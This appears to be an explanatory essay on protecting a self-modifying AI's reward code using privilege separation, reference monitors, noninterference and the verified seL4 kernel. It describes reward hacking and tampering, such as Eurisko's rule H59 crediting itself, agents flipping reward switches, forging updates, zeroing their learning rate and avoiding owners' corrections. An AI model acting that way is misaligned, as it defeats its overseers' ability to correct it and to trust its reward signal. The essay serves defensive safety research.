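# Privilege separation and secure enclaves for protecting a mind's reward code

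## Why a mind might need protection from editing its own reward

Many learning programs score their own performance and change their behaviour to raise the score. If such a program can also edit its own code, it can raise the score by editing the part that computes it, and the score then no longer measures performance. Computer security has long dealt with the related problem of keeping a program from altering other code on the same machine. Its techniques include privilege separation, in which only a small part of a program holds dangerous rights, and secure enclaves, regions of a computer that the hardware shields from everything else running there. It is a fairly old question whether these techniques could protect the scoring code of a self-editing program, and one programmer had to improvise an answer in the early years of artificial intelligence.

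### Eurisko and the rule that credited itself

Eurisko was a program for making discoveries, conceived in 1976 by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University. *EURISKO*, his 1983 journal paper, describes its design and results. The program stored everything it worked with as records with labelled slots. A record might describe a mathematical function, a weapon in a war game or a heuristic, meaning a rule of thumb for finding new ideas. A slot called Worth held a number between 0 and 1,000, and Eurisko preferred rules with a higher Worth, other things being equal. Heuristics were records too, so the program's heuristics could rewrite them. Even the main control loop was stored in the same editable form. Lenat wanted Eurisko to improve that loop, but its attempts always produced bugs.

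The method worked best in areas that nobody had searched thoroughly. Eurisko designed the fleets that won a national tournament of the space war game Traveller in 1981 and again in 1982, largely by exploiting loopholes in the rules. Under one rule, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

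Eurisko also found a loophole in its own scoring. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues examined it with some excitement but could not at first see what it did so well. When they monitored it more closely, they found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. A year later, the journalist George Johnson gave much the same account in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). He wrote that the rule looked for the new concepts with the highest values and put its name in the slot that recorded who had created them.

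Lenat found this kind of trick hard to stop. The obvious remedy was to add a check, but the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, which would have included the check. Lenat eventually set up "a small 'meta-level' of protected code" that the rest of the system could not modify.

The paper gives this remedy a single sentence, and does not explain what enforced the protection or which code it covered. Later accounts are more definite than the original. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, a 2014 survey, described the fix as separating the source code of the reward function from the code that Eurisko could modify. That would not have been enough by itself. On Lenat's description H59 left the formula for Worth alone and falsified the credit records that fed into it, so the protected code must also have controlled who could write to those records, or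 at least have checked them. (Yampolskiy also quotes a passage about Eurisko "committing suicide" overnight and credits it to the 1983 paper, which contains no such passage.)

It may now be possible to find out what Lenat did. The programmer White_Flame reported, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, that Eurisko's code had turned up in a Stanford archive in November 2023, among files that were password-protected until Lenat's death. Another enthusiast has since run the program with almost no changes.

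### Mind, evaluator and wireheading

A *mind* here means an agent running as software that can inspect and change at least some of its own code, memory or parameters (the numbers that a learning system adjusts as it trains). It need not be conscious. The *evaluator* is the component that turns information about the mind and its world into a reward, and the *reward code* is the evaluator's program and parameters. In Eurisko, the evaluator was the machinery that set Worth. H59 is an early and very small example of *wireheading*, which means obtaining reward by acting on the reward system directly instead of doing what the reward was meant to track.

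The word "wireheading" comes from brain research. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that rats would work for an electric current to certain parts of the brain. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) recounts that the finding began as an accident, when an electrode missed its target and the rat kept going back to the corner of the box where it had received the current. When the experimenters gave a rat a lever that switched on the current, it pressed about once every five seconds. After they disconnected the lever, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. A rat that had gone without food for a day stopped at the point in a maze where it received the current and never went on to the food. The rats depended on experimenters to install the wire, but a mind that can edit its own code could do the equivalent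 unaided.

### Some vocabulary from computer security

A program on a disk is a list of instructions. A running copy of it is called a *process*. The process consists of the instructions, the memory they use and a record of how far the computer has got through them. An ordinary laptop runs many processes at once, and a fault in one should not corrupt the others. The *kernel*, the core of the operating system, starts processes, divides memory and processor time among them, and operates the disk and network for them.

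A *privilege* is a right to do something that other code may not do. The most basic privileges belong to the kernel, and the processor enforces them by running in two modes. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, code in kernel mode can read and write any memory, use any device, read or write any part of the disk and send any message over the network. In user mode, where ordinary processes run, code can do only what the kernel has granted, and limits on memory access stop it from overwriting the kernel. The textbook chapter *The Kernel Abstraction* compares the processor to a prison warden who at other times becomes an inmate in a padded cell, because the same processor is completely trusted in one mode and completely untrusted in the other.

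A process in user mode must request access to files and network connections from the kernel. *Mechanism*, another textbook chapter, by Arpaci-Dusseau, describes the procedure. The process executes a special instruction, called a trap, which simultaneously switches the processor to kernel mode and hands control to the kernel. The kernel has already given the hardware a table of where its handling code begins, so the process cannot jump to any other point in the kernel. The kernel checks the request and either carries it out or refuses it, and a second special instruction returns the processor to user mode. Most operating systems offer a few hundred requests of this kind.

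Suppose the reward code sat in the kernel's memory and the mind ran as an ordinary process. If the mind tried to overwrite the reward code, the processor would block the write and pass control to the kernel. Eurisko at first had no such separation, so its rules had the same privileges as any safeguard against them.

Whether a line like this is good enough depends on which attacks the designers were worried about. A *threat model* is a statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker can do and what is assumed to be safe. Calling a system "secure" means very little without one. For example, a bank might design its website on the assumption that attackers can send it any message over the internet but cannot enter the server room. A burglar with a key to the room could still rob the bank, because the designers never claimed to prevent that attack.

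The part of a system assumed to be safe is called the *trusted computing base*. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in the glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware, firmware (the software built into devices) and other software, that together enforce a security policy. In practice, it is everything that must work correctly for a protection to hold. For the boundary between a process and the kernel, that includes the processor as well as the kernel. Engineers try to keep the base small because a fault anywhere in it can undo the protection.

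Lenat's meta-level was also small, but it depended on Lisp, the programming language in which Eurisko was written, and on the machine underneath. Eurisko could meddle at that level. While experimenting with Lisp's own functions, it found a bug that slowed one of them, which Lisp's maintainers then fixed. Later it worked out the concept of an atom, one of the indivisible items from which Lisp builds its data, and began overwriting information that the language kept with its atoms. Lenat joked that Eurisko, like humankind, had discovered atoms and could now destroy its environment, and added that this was hard to prevent. Even a protected meta-level could therefore be no safer than the Lisp environment it ran in.

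### Proposals to isolate the reward, 2016 and 2018

By the 2010s the typical learning agent was a neural network rather than a collection of Lisp rules, and researchers often trained it by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) has a section on "reward hacking", its term for getting reward in ways that satisfy the letter of the reward function but defeat its purpose. The section's first example is a buffer overflow, a security flaw in which a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than fits there and the excess overwrites the memory next to it. An agent that discovered such a flaw in its reward function could use it to get an extremely high reward, and to the agent this would be a strategy like any other.

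Amodei and colleagues also pointed out that in reinforcement learning theory, reward comes directly from the environment, whereas in a real system some sensor or set of transistors has to compute it. An agent with a wide enough range of action could tamper with that hardware. They noted that this failure is often called wireheading, and thought it a particularly difficult form of reward hacking to avoid.

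Their list of ten possible remedies covers isolation in one sentence, in the entry on careful engineering. They wrote that security methods that isolate the agent from its reward signal through a *sandbox*, a confined space in which a program can run without touching what lies outside, "could also be useful". They did not expect such engineering to catch every bug, but they suggested that it might be possible to build a small, highly reliable "core" agent to keep the rest of the agent in order, an idea similar to Lenat's meta-level. Another entry proposed training the reward function in advance and then fixing it, so that the agent could not influence it. The drawback is that the reward function could then learn nothing more, so further training could not correct its mistakes.

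A sandbox would not prevent some of the other failures described in the same paper. In one hypothetical example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess closes its eyes, while its reward code runs exactly as written.

Two years later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) drew this distinction explicitly in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In their scheme, people give feedback on an agent's behaviour, a *reward model* learns from the feedback to predict what people want, and the agent trains on the model's scores. They used *reward gaming* to mean exploiting a mistake in what the reward function rewards, and *reward tampering* to mean interfering with the process that computes the reward. An experiment on Atari video games, which they reproduced from earlier work, shows gaming without tampering. Researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent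 against it. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its score in the actual game collapsed.

For tampering, they drew on a formal treatment by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter and listed four places where an agent might interfere: the feedback that trains the reward model, the observations the model reads, the code that implements it, and the register (a storage cell in the processor) that holds the resulting number. A more accurate reward model would not protect any of these. They wrote that developers "might have to strengthen the integrity" of the machine and the code on which the reward model runs, and of the feedback that trains it.

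Their example of tampering was Super Mario World, a game in which a player can execute arbitrary code and so could in theory program a higher score. They deliberately wrote "might" because they considered the existing examples somewhat contrived, and they left open whether tampering would be a problem in practice for people who followed good software design. That was a reasonable view in 2018, before AI agents routinely wrote and ran code on the same machines as the programs that graded them. Both papers present isolation as a direction for research, without giving a design.

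### Keeping out the mind that the evaluator serves

Security engineers normally set up a boundary to keep strangers out or to contain a part of the system that may be faulty. In either case, the protected side can work without whatever is on the other side. For example, a kernel that shuts down a misbehaving process keeps running as before.

Engineers can't completely isolate an evaluator from the mind it scores, because the evaluator has to take in information about what the mind does, and its output has to change how the mind behaves. Information must therefore cross the boundary in both directions for as long as the mind goes on learning. Learning also pushes the mind towards whatever raises its reward, and a way through the boundary would count as an improvement like any other. This can happen without malice, since H59 came out of an ordinary search for useful rules. The owners may also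 want the mind to repair and improve its own software, possibly including the reward code.

Opinions on how well isolation could protect reward code were divided before either proposal appeared. Yampolskiy expected a hidden or hardwired reward function to work for early systems but backfire with superintelligent ones. Settling the question requires examining each design's threat model and trusted computing base, and asking which of its assumptions still hold when the untrusted process is the mind itself.

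## The parts of the reward path and what must not change

The *reward path* is the software and hardware that turn an event in the world into a change in the mind's behaviour. Sensors and logs supply information to the reward code, the reward code computes a number, the machine stores that number, and the *learning rule* changes the mind's behaviour in response to it. An attacker could interfere at any of these points, and protecting one does little to protect the others.

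### Six things an attacker could alter

| Part | Ordinary job | What altering it would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | Computes the reward | Any score at all, such as the maximum in every situation |
| Parameters | Tell the code how much each thing is worth | The same program rewards different things |
| Inputs | Tell the code what has happened | Correct code rewards events that never took place |
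| Stored reward | Holds the result until the learning rule reads it | A false score, even if every earlier step worked |
| Learning rule | Changes behaviour in response to reward | The mind keeps its present behaviour whatever it scores |
| Update route | Lets the owners correct the code and parameters | The attacker installs its own version or blocks corrections |

Eurisko's H59 falsified the credit records, which are inputs to the reward path. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an attack further along the path. In its example, a chess program earns 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A referee looks at the board and issues the reward, but the program receives only what its reward sensor reports. If the program rigs the sensor to report 1 whatever the referee decides, it no longer has any reason to play well.

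Reinforcement learning theory mostly assumes that the reward an agent observes always equals the true reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls this the secure feedback assumption and presents a simulated 3D world without it. The stored reward there is the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push like any other object. To record a reward, the simulator places the "offset" block at the right distance from where the "base" block originally stood. Pushing the offset block therefore corrupts the reading only until the simulator records the next reward, but pushing the base block makes every later reading wrong. Once the base block has moved five units to the left, a true reward of 1 reads as 6. In an ordinary computer, the corresponding attacks would be to overwrite the stored number once, or to change the address where the learning rule looks for it.

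The learning rule is a slightly odd target, because altering it need not raise the reward. A mind could set its learning rate, which controls how far each reward shifts its parameters, to zero. It would then keep behaving as it does now, and its owners could no longer correct it through reward. A mind that wanted to preserve its present aims would have more reason to do this than one that wanted a high score.

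The update route exists to fix mistakes in the reward code. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own, with a reward function that always returns the maximum. Blocking direct writes to the reward code wouldn't prevent this, because the machine would install the forged update like any other.

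### A model in which actions can change the reward function

Everitt and colleagues put these possibilities into a mathematical model. Time runs in steps. At step t the world is in a state Sₜ, the agent takes an action Aₜ, and it receives the reward

Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ).

Θₜ (theta) stands for whatever can vary about the reward function at time t, including its program. It covers the first two rows of the table. The designers intended a version Θ*, which may differ from the one the machine is running. In the standard theory Θ never changes, but in this model the next version, Θₜ₊₁, depends on Θₜ, Θ*, the state of the world and the agent's action. The dependence on Θ* represents people correcting the function, and the dependence on the action lets the agent tamper with it.

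An action can therefore raise the reward by changing the world, which is what the designers want, or by changing Θ. The paper defines an agent as having an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if the agent can cause it and the event would increase the reward the agent observes. A standard reward-maximizing agent may thus have an instrumental goal to change Θ, unless its reward function already gives the maximum in every state. Everitt and colleagues reason from diagrams of cause and effect, which can't prove that the agent has this goal. A path from Θ to the reward shows only that the incentive could exist, although a missing path would prove that it is absent.

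The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) sorts reward tampering into three kinds:

- *Wireheading*, in a narrower sense than usual, means rewriting the code of the reward function.
- *Feedback tampering* means influencing the people whose judgements train it.
- *Input tampering* means manipulating what it reads.

Everitt and colleagues group wireheading and feedback tampering as tampering with the reward function, because both change Θ. Input tampering leaves Θ unchanged. One of their examples is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving.

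Somebody has to decide which part of the world is the reward function and which influences on it are proper, because the mathematics alone does not define tampering. A designer who wants to protect reward code must make the same decision before there is a boundary to enforce.

### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's running example is a small puzzle, and a playable version is part of DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a public collection of test environments. An agent walks around a grid and pushes objects by walking into them. There are one diamond, three rocks and a goal area of four squares. The owners want the diamond in the goal area and the rocks kept out. At every step the agent receives

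reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area).

Θ consists of two parameters, which start at their correct values, d = 1 and r = −1. Each parameter is also a switch on the floor that flips between 1 and −1 when the agent walks over it. An episode lasts at most 100 steps.

Suppose an honest agent needs 10 steps to push the diamond into place and then earns 1 in each of the remaining 90 steps, for a return of 90. Another agent walks over the rock switch, which sets r to 1, and then pushes everything into the goal area. If this takes 40 steps, it earns 1 + 3 = 4 in each of the remaining 60 steps, for a return of 240, not counting anything it earned earlier. By the owners' standard, the result is worth 1 − 3 = −2 per step, or −120 over those 60 steps. Tampering would still earn a higher return than honest behavior if the preparations took 77 steps, because the remaining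 23 steps would earn 4 each, for a return of 92.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a more general result. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and suppose that some tampering action always yields 1 and is available in every state. Honest work yields at most h on average, where h is less than 1. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Tampering at every step is then worth

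1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

and no plan can do better. One step of honest work, followed by the best possible future, is worth at most h + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − h. If honest work earns 0.95, every honest step costs the agent at least 0.05, however much or little it cares about the future.

This is a short proof with strong premises. The important one for security is that the tampering action is always available, because access controls are meant to make that false. The proof also assumes that the agent chooses its actions to maximize the reward it will receive, and designers might be able to change that instead.

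### Judging the future by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues trace the alternative to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 described "Gödel machines", agents that can change any part of their own source code, including their reward function. He proposed that such an agent should predict the states each plan would lead to and score them with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimization*. At time k, a standard agent maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over later steps, scoring each step with the reward function that will be in place then. The alternative agent maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), scoring every later step with the reward function it has at time k.

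That one change reverses the result of the puzzle. Before the agent moves, r is −1. The agent can foresee that walking over the switch would bring in 240 points, but it scores the resulting heap of rocks by its present standard and gets −120. The honest plan scores 90. Flipping the switch and then pushing only the diamond would bring no benefit and probably waste a few steps. The switch still works, but no plan that uses it beats honest play, so the agent no longer has an incentive to change Θ.

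The result requires the reward function to score states of the world and attach no value to Θ itself. The function must also be private, affecting the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read it, the agent may want to rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Attestation, in which hardware reports which code a machine has loaded, would break this privacy condition by design.

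A further complication is that the agent's reward function may change later, for example because its owners correct it. In the paper's own version of the puzzle, the parameters start out wrong and reward rocks instead of diamonds. A user stands in the agent's way and sets them right if the agent passes. Everitt and colleagues consider two designs, both of which score the future by the present reward function:

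- An agent that takes the coming change into account foresees that, after the correction, it would stop gathering rocks. By its present standard this would be a loss, so it walks around the user and gathers rocks.
- An agent that ignores the coming change plans as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it passes, receives the correction and gathers the diamond.

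The agent that looks ahead will protect its reward code from its owners as well as from intruders. This is feedback tampering, and it arises from the same reasoning that removed the incentive to touch the switch. The agent that ignores the change accepts corrections, but it won't guard the code against accidents. *The Veto Variable* (2026), summarizing earlier work by Everitt, Hutter and others, notes that such an agent may modify itself in harmful ways because it has no reason not to. The owners may not have chosen between the two kinds of agent deliberately. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses of two standard learning algorithms, suggesting that some versions of SARSA may naturally produce agents that take the change into account, while Q-learning may produce agents that ignore it.

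Everitt and colleagues also discuss designs in which the agent treats its owners' wishes as fixed but unknown, and their corrections as evidence of what those wishes are. Such an agent can plan for corrections without resisting them. It has an incentive to get more evidence, which is mostly welcome, though Everitt and colleagues say the agent might forcefully interrogate the user.

None of this prevents input tampering. In a third version of the puzzle, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. By walking over a special tile, the agent can add a fake diamond to its view, like sticking a small picture on a camera lens. With four fake diamonds in view, it earns 4 points per step at the goal area, against 1 for the real diamond. Its present reward function also awards 4, because the agent hasn't changed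 that function. The paper's main remedy is to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations, since an agent that adds a fake diamond to its view need not believe the diamond is real. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly.

### Whether the mind is an attacker

If a mind judges the future by its present reward function, its reward code needs protection mainly from accidents, bugs and outsiders. If it maximizes the reward it will actually receive, the code needs protection from the mind itself, which may be the most capable attacker its owners ever face. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that tampering is "a uniquely rational solution" for an agent intent on maximizing reward, and that the agent would also want to stop people from switching it off or ending the tampering. A simple agent might associate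 reward with doing what people want, but one that understood how its reward was produced could see a more direct way to get it.

Both arguments are valid for the agents they describe, but it is unclear which sort of agent a training process produces. Until recently, there was little practical evidence that anyone could train the safer sort. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the idea by filtering the experiences an agent learns from. When an experience's reward differs noticeably from what the agent expected, the filter simulates two short courses of further training, one with the experience and one without it. It scores the two resulting agents using the current estimate of what is worth doing, and discards the experience if including it would lower the score.

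Opryshko and colleagues tested the filter in four grid puzzles and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. In their version of rocks and diamonds, the switch raises the reward for a rock from −1 to 10. The ordinary learning algorithms exploited the flaws in the rewards. With the filter, the same algorithms ended up performing about as well as agents trained on the true reward, which the filtered agents never saw. They also proved that if the estimate of an agent's true performance is never off by more than ε, the filter rejects any experience that would make true performance worse by more than 2ε.

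This is encouraging, but the filter needs a good initial estimate. The agents first had to train on data free of tampering, which for the grid puzzles meant building a safe copy of each one without the switch or its equivalent. The agents in these tests also did not edit their own code. A mind that can edit its own code could also edit the filter, which would then be like the checks that Lenat could not rely on in Eurisko. A mind that judged by its present reward function would have no motive to remove the filter, but a bug could still remove it.

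Everitt and colleagues prefer working on incentives to isolating or encrypting the reward process, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most defences. That is a good reason not to rely on isolation alone, but their designs depend on the mind continuing to use the planning method its designers gave it, and a self-editing mind might not. Using both approaches is therefore better. Good incentives would make the mind less inclined to attack the isolation boundary, and the boundary would limit the damage if the work on incentives had failed. Since owners can't yet reliably tell whether that work has succeeded, a cautious threat model should treat the mind as an attacker.

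### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced a property called *noninterference*, which makes the security goal precise. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with a certain set of commands affects what the second group sees. The users can be processes. In one of the paper's examples, if the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file do not interfere with a user, they can never change what that user reads from the file.

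To apply the definition, imagine a complete history w of everything that all the processes on a machine have done. Let purge(w) be the same history with every action of the mind deleted. (The word "purge" comes from Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, a later restatement of the theory.) The reward code is safe from the mind if

code(w) = code(purge(w)) for every possible history w,

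where code(w) is the reward code that the evaluator reads at the end. Suppose the mind tries to replace the reward code with a program that always returns 1, and the kernel refuses. The evaluator then reads the same code that it would have read if the mind had done nothing, and this history passes the test.

The definition also covers indirect attacks that a list of forbidden operations might miss. The mind might get another process to overwrite the code, or fill the disk so that an update from the owners failed to install. In both cases the evaluator would read something different from what it would have read without the mind, so the system would fail the test. Rushby similarly argues that when a security policy consists of access rules, it is easy to build a system that follows the letter of the policy and is still obviously insecure.

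However, the reward has to fail the same test. Let reward(w) be the reward at the end of history w. If reward(w) equalled reward(purge(w)) for every history, the mind would receive the same reward whatever it did and could learn nothing from it. So the mind's conduct must affect the code's output without changing the code itself.

A boundary around the evaluator needs at least two openings, one for evidence to enter and one for the reward to leave. This rules out full isolation, which Goguen and Meseguer define as nothing flowing into or out of a group.

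Security researchers use the term *channel control* for rules that let one part of a system influence another only through specified channels. Rushby's example is a device that encrypts messages before they go out on a network. The side that handles readable text must be able to influence the side connected to the network, or no message could leave, but it may do so only through the encryption unit or a bypass that carries the addresses. The corresponding rule for a mind would be that its conduct may affect the reward only through the evaluator's official inputs. Such rules have proved difficult to state correctly. Rushby, who used a computer to check his own proof, reports that Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt was wrong and argues that a key theorem in a later treatment was wrong too.

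A channel-control policy governs where information flows, but that information may still be false. Rushby notes in a footnote that specifying what the encryption unit and the bypass must do is a separate problem. In the fake-diamond puzzle, the false picture arrives through the proper input and the reward code stays intact, so the agent could collect 4 points per step without violating a perfectly enforced policy. The theory also covers only the influences included in its model of the system. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge that users may get information by means outside the system, which they do not try to describe.

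The owners also need a way to correct the reward code. Goguen and Meseguer give a policy that could be adapted for this, in which commands to change anyone's permissions take effect only when one designated user, the security officer, issues them. If the policy applied to the reward code, only the owners' updates would take effect. But the owners decide what to correct partly by watching the mind, so its conduct still influences Θ through them. Strict noninterference would require them either to never update the reward code or to choose their updates without looking at anything the mind had done. Otherwise, a mind with no write access could still change its reward code by misleading the people who maintain it.

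## Reference monitors and privilege separation

A policy about who may change the reward code has no effect until some component enforces it. Security engineers call this component a *reference monitor*. It checks every access to protected objects against the policy. Anderson (1972) set out three requirements for a reference monitor in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*.

The US Air Force commissioned the study because it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The usual defence at the time was a barrier around the machine and its users. Anderson's panel considered a malicious user who already had a legitimate account inside the barrier and could write and run any program. A mind that runs on the same machine as its reward code is in much the same position.

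### Anderson's three requirements

Anderson presents the policy as a table. It has a row for each *subject*, meaning a user or program that can act, and a column for each *object*, meaning something a subject can act on. Part of a simple policy for a mind might look like this:

| | Mind's own code | Reward code | Latest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind | read, write | none | read |
| Evaluator | none | read, execute | write |
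| Update monitor | none | read, write | none |

The component that enforces the table has to meet these requirements:

- It must be tamperproof, because a program that can alter it can switch off the checks.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs run with the checks suspended, Anderson counts those programs as part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamperproof and small enough to analyse.
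- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that the checks work in every case.

Anderson's example of failure was a commercial computer, the HIS 635, with an operating system called GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call GCOS III, which mostly ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS III did not qualify as a reference monitor itself. With its supporting software it came to 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and it was not tamperproof, since testers had broken into it several times.

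Anderson did not think such break-in tests could show that a system was secure. Every team the panel knew of had broken in, but if one had failed, nobody would yet have known whether the system was secure.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, drew eight design principles from experience with systems like these. Three of them are especially relevant to reward code:

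- *Least privilege*: every program and user should have only the rights that the job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and reduces the number of programs that someone has to inspect after a right has been misused.
- *Complete mediation*: the system must check every access to every object, including while it starts up, recovers from a failure, shuts down or undergoes maintenance. Designers should be wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the rights may have changed since.
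- *Economy of mechanism*: the design should be as small and simple as possible. Mistakes that open an unwanted path do not show up in normal use, because ordinary users do not try such paths. People have to find them by methods such as reading the code line by line.

A mind that learns from reward may well find a path to its reward code that years of ordinary use did not reveal.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Those two principles are close to Anderson's requirements that the monitor be small and always invoked.

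### How OpenSSH divides its privileges

OpenSSH is a program for logging in to a computer over a network. Its server needs *superuser* rights, the highest that a Unix system grants. At first, the whole process that handled a connection had those rights, so a bug in the code that read network data could give a stranger control of the machine. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they divided the process in two.

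The *monitor* keeps the superuser rights. The *worker* handles all the network traffic, and before it does so it gives up its rights, takes on an otherwise unused user identity and confines itself to an empty directory where it cannot create files. When the worker needs something that requires privilege, it sends the monitor a short message containing a length, a number for the type of request and the details. A login with a password proceeds as follows:

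1. The worker asks for some numbers that it needs to set up encryption. The monitor reads them from a file that the worker cannot open.
2. The worker sends a digest of the values exchanged so far, and the monitor signs it to prove the server's identity. The worker gets the signature but never the private key.
3. The worker sends the user's name, and the monitor replies whether that user may log in.
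4. The worker passes on the password, and the monitor replies whether it is correct.
5. If it is, the worker hands over a record of the session and exits. The monitor starts a new worker that has that user's rights and no others.

The monitor tracks the login's progress and accepts only requests allowed at the current stage. If the worker sends an invalid request, the monitor shuts down.

After the division, 8,391 of about 26,000 lines of code (32.3%) still ran with special privileges. Nearly half of these belonged to a cryptography library that OpenSSH uses, and the monitor took only 900 lines. Provos and colleagues reasoned that if bugs are spread evenly through the code, about two thirds of them would no longer give an attacker extra privileges. They also found that the division would have limited the damage from several known flaws, including one in an outside compression library that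 no inspection of OpenSSH's own code could have revealed. The effect on speed was negligible, with a compressed login taking 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. According to OpenSSH's documentation, privilege separation is now mandatory.

The monitor checks only the requests the worker sends it, so the kernel has to stop the worker from bypassing the monitor. Provos and colleagues assumed the kernel would do this, but admitted in a footnote that this is not always true. A bug in OpenBSD, a Unix system known for its attention to security, had let attackers run their own code inside the kernel.

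### A refused write and an approved update

In a mind built on the same plan, the unprivileged worker would contain nearly everything, including the planning, the learned parameters and the code that rewrites other code. Only a small *update monitor* could write to the reward code. The evaluator could run that code but not alter it.

Suppose a mind may use 50,000 memory addresses starting at 100,000, and it tries to overwrite the first instruction of its reward code, at address 200,000. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a simple hardware defence, a register that holds the lowest address a program may use and the length of its range.

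1. The mind executes an instruction to store a value at address 200,000. The hardware finds that the address is out of range, blocks the instruction and passes control to the kernel.
2. The mind tries to load a larger range into the register. The processor permits this only in kernel mode, and the mind runs in user mode.
3. The mind tries to switch the processor to kernel mode. It can do this only with a trap, which hands control to the kernel at the same moment.
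4. The mind uses a trap to request write access to the reward code. The kernel looks up the mind's row in the policy, finds no such right and refuses.
5. The mind sends the update monitor the bytes that it wants written. The update monitor has no request type for direct writes, so it refuses too.

The kernel keeps its table of address ranges in memory that the mind also cannot reach, so the hardware that protects the reward code protects the kernel as well.

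Suppose the mind finds that the reward code mistakenly counts a diamond twice when two cameras see it. The mind can propose a correction.

1. The mind sends the update monitor a proposal containing the corrected code.
2. The update monitor checks the length and format, and copies the proposal into its own memory. The mind can no longer change it.
3. The owners read and test the copy. If they approve it, they sign it with a key that they keep on another machine.
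4. The update monitor checks that the signature matches the copy exactly and that the version number is higher than the current one. Without the check on the version number, the mind could reuse an old signature to bring back an old mistake.
5. The update monitor waits for the evaluator to finish its current score, installs the new code and reports success to the mind.

The mind gets its correction without write access to the reward code, just as OpenSSH's worker gets a signature without having the key. A cautious design might require two owners to sign with separate keys. This follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege, under which no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to compromise the system.

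The update monitor differs from OpenSSH's monitor in two ways. OpenSSH's monitor can look up whether a password is correct, but there is no list of correct reward functions, so the update monitor can establish who approved an update but not whether it is an improvement. Shutting down is also a less suitable response to an invalid request. When OpenSSH's monitor shuts down, an intruder loses the connection, but a mind that wanted to avoid correction might want the update monitor to stop. Pausing the mind as well would be safer.

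### What the seL4 proofs establish

Both sequences depend on the kernel, and most kernels are very large. Heiser (2020), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, puts Linux at about 20 million lines of code and estimates that it contains tens of thousands of bugs. seL4, which Heiser's group developed, has about 10,000 lines. It is a *microkernel*, so file systems, network software and device drivers run as ordinary processes, and the kernel does little more than isolate processes and control how they communicate.

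*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the group's proofs about the kernel. The central proof shows that the kernel's C code can do only what its specification, a mathematical description of how the kernel should behave, allows. If the assumptions hold, no request from a process can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or subvert it with a buffer overflow. A further proof connects the C code to the binary code that the processor runs, so it would also expose most compiler errors.

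The result that bears most directly on reward code is the integrity theorem of Sewell, Winwood and colleagues (2011), in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*. Let p be a policy, s the state of the machine when a process calls the kernel, and s′ its state when the kernel has finished. The theorem establishes that integrity(p, s, s′) holds for every call. Roughly, this means that each item in memory meets one of three conditions:

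- it belongs to the calling process;
- it is the same in s′ as it was in s;
- it has changed in a way that p permits, such as by the delivery of a message.

The property also carries over from one call to the next:

if integrity(p, s₀, s₁) and integrity(p, s₁, s₂), then integrity(p, s₀, s₂).

If the policy gives the mind no way to write to the reward code, no sequence of kernel calls by the mind, however long, will change that code. A related theorem limits how rights can spread between components.

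The integrity theorem assumes nothing about the calling process's code, so it suits a mind that edits itself. Sewell and colleagues always allow components to "reconfigure themselves arbitrarily" because they wanted to include programs too large to verify, such as a whole copy of Linux.

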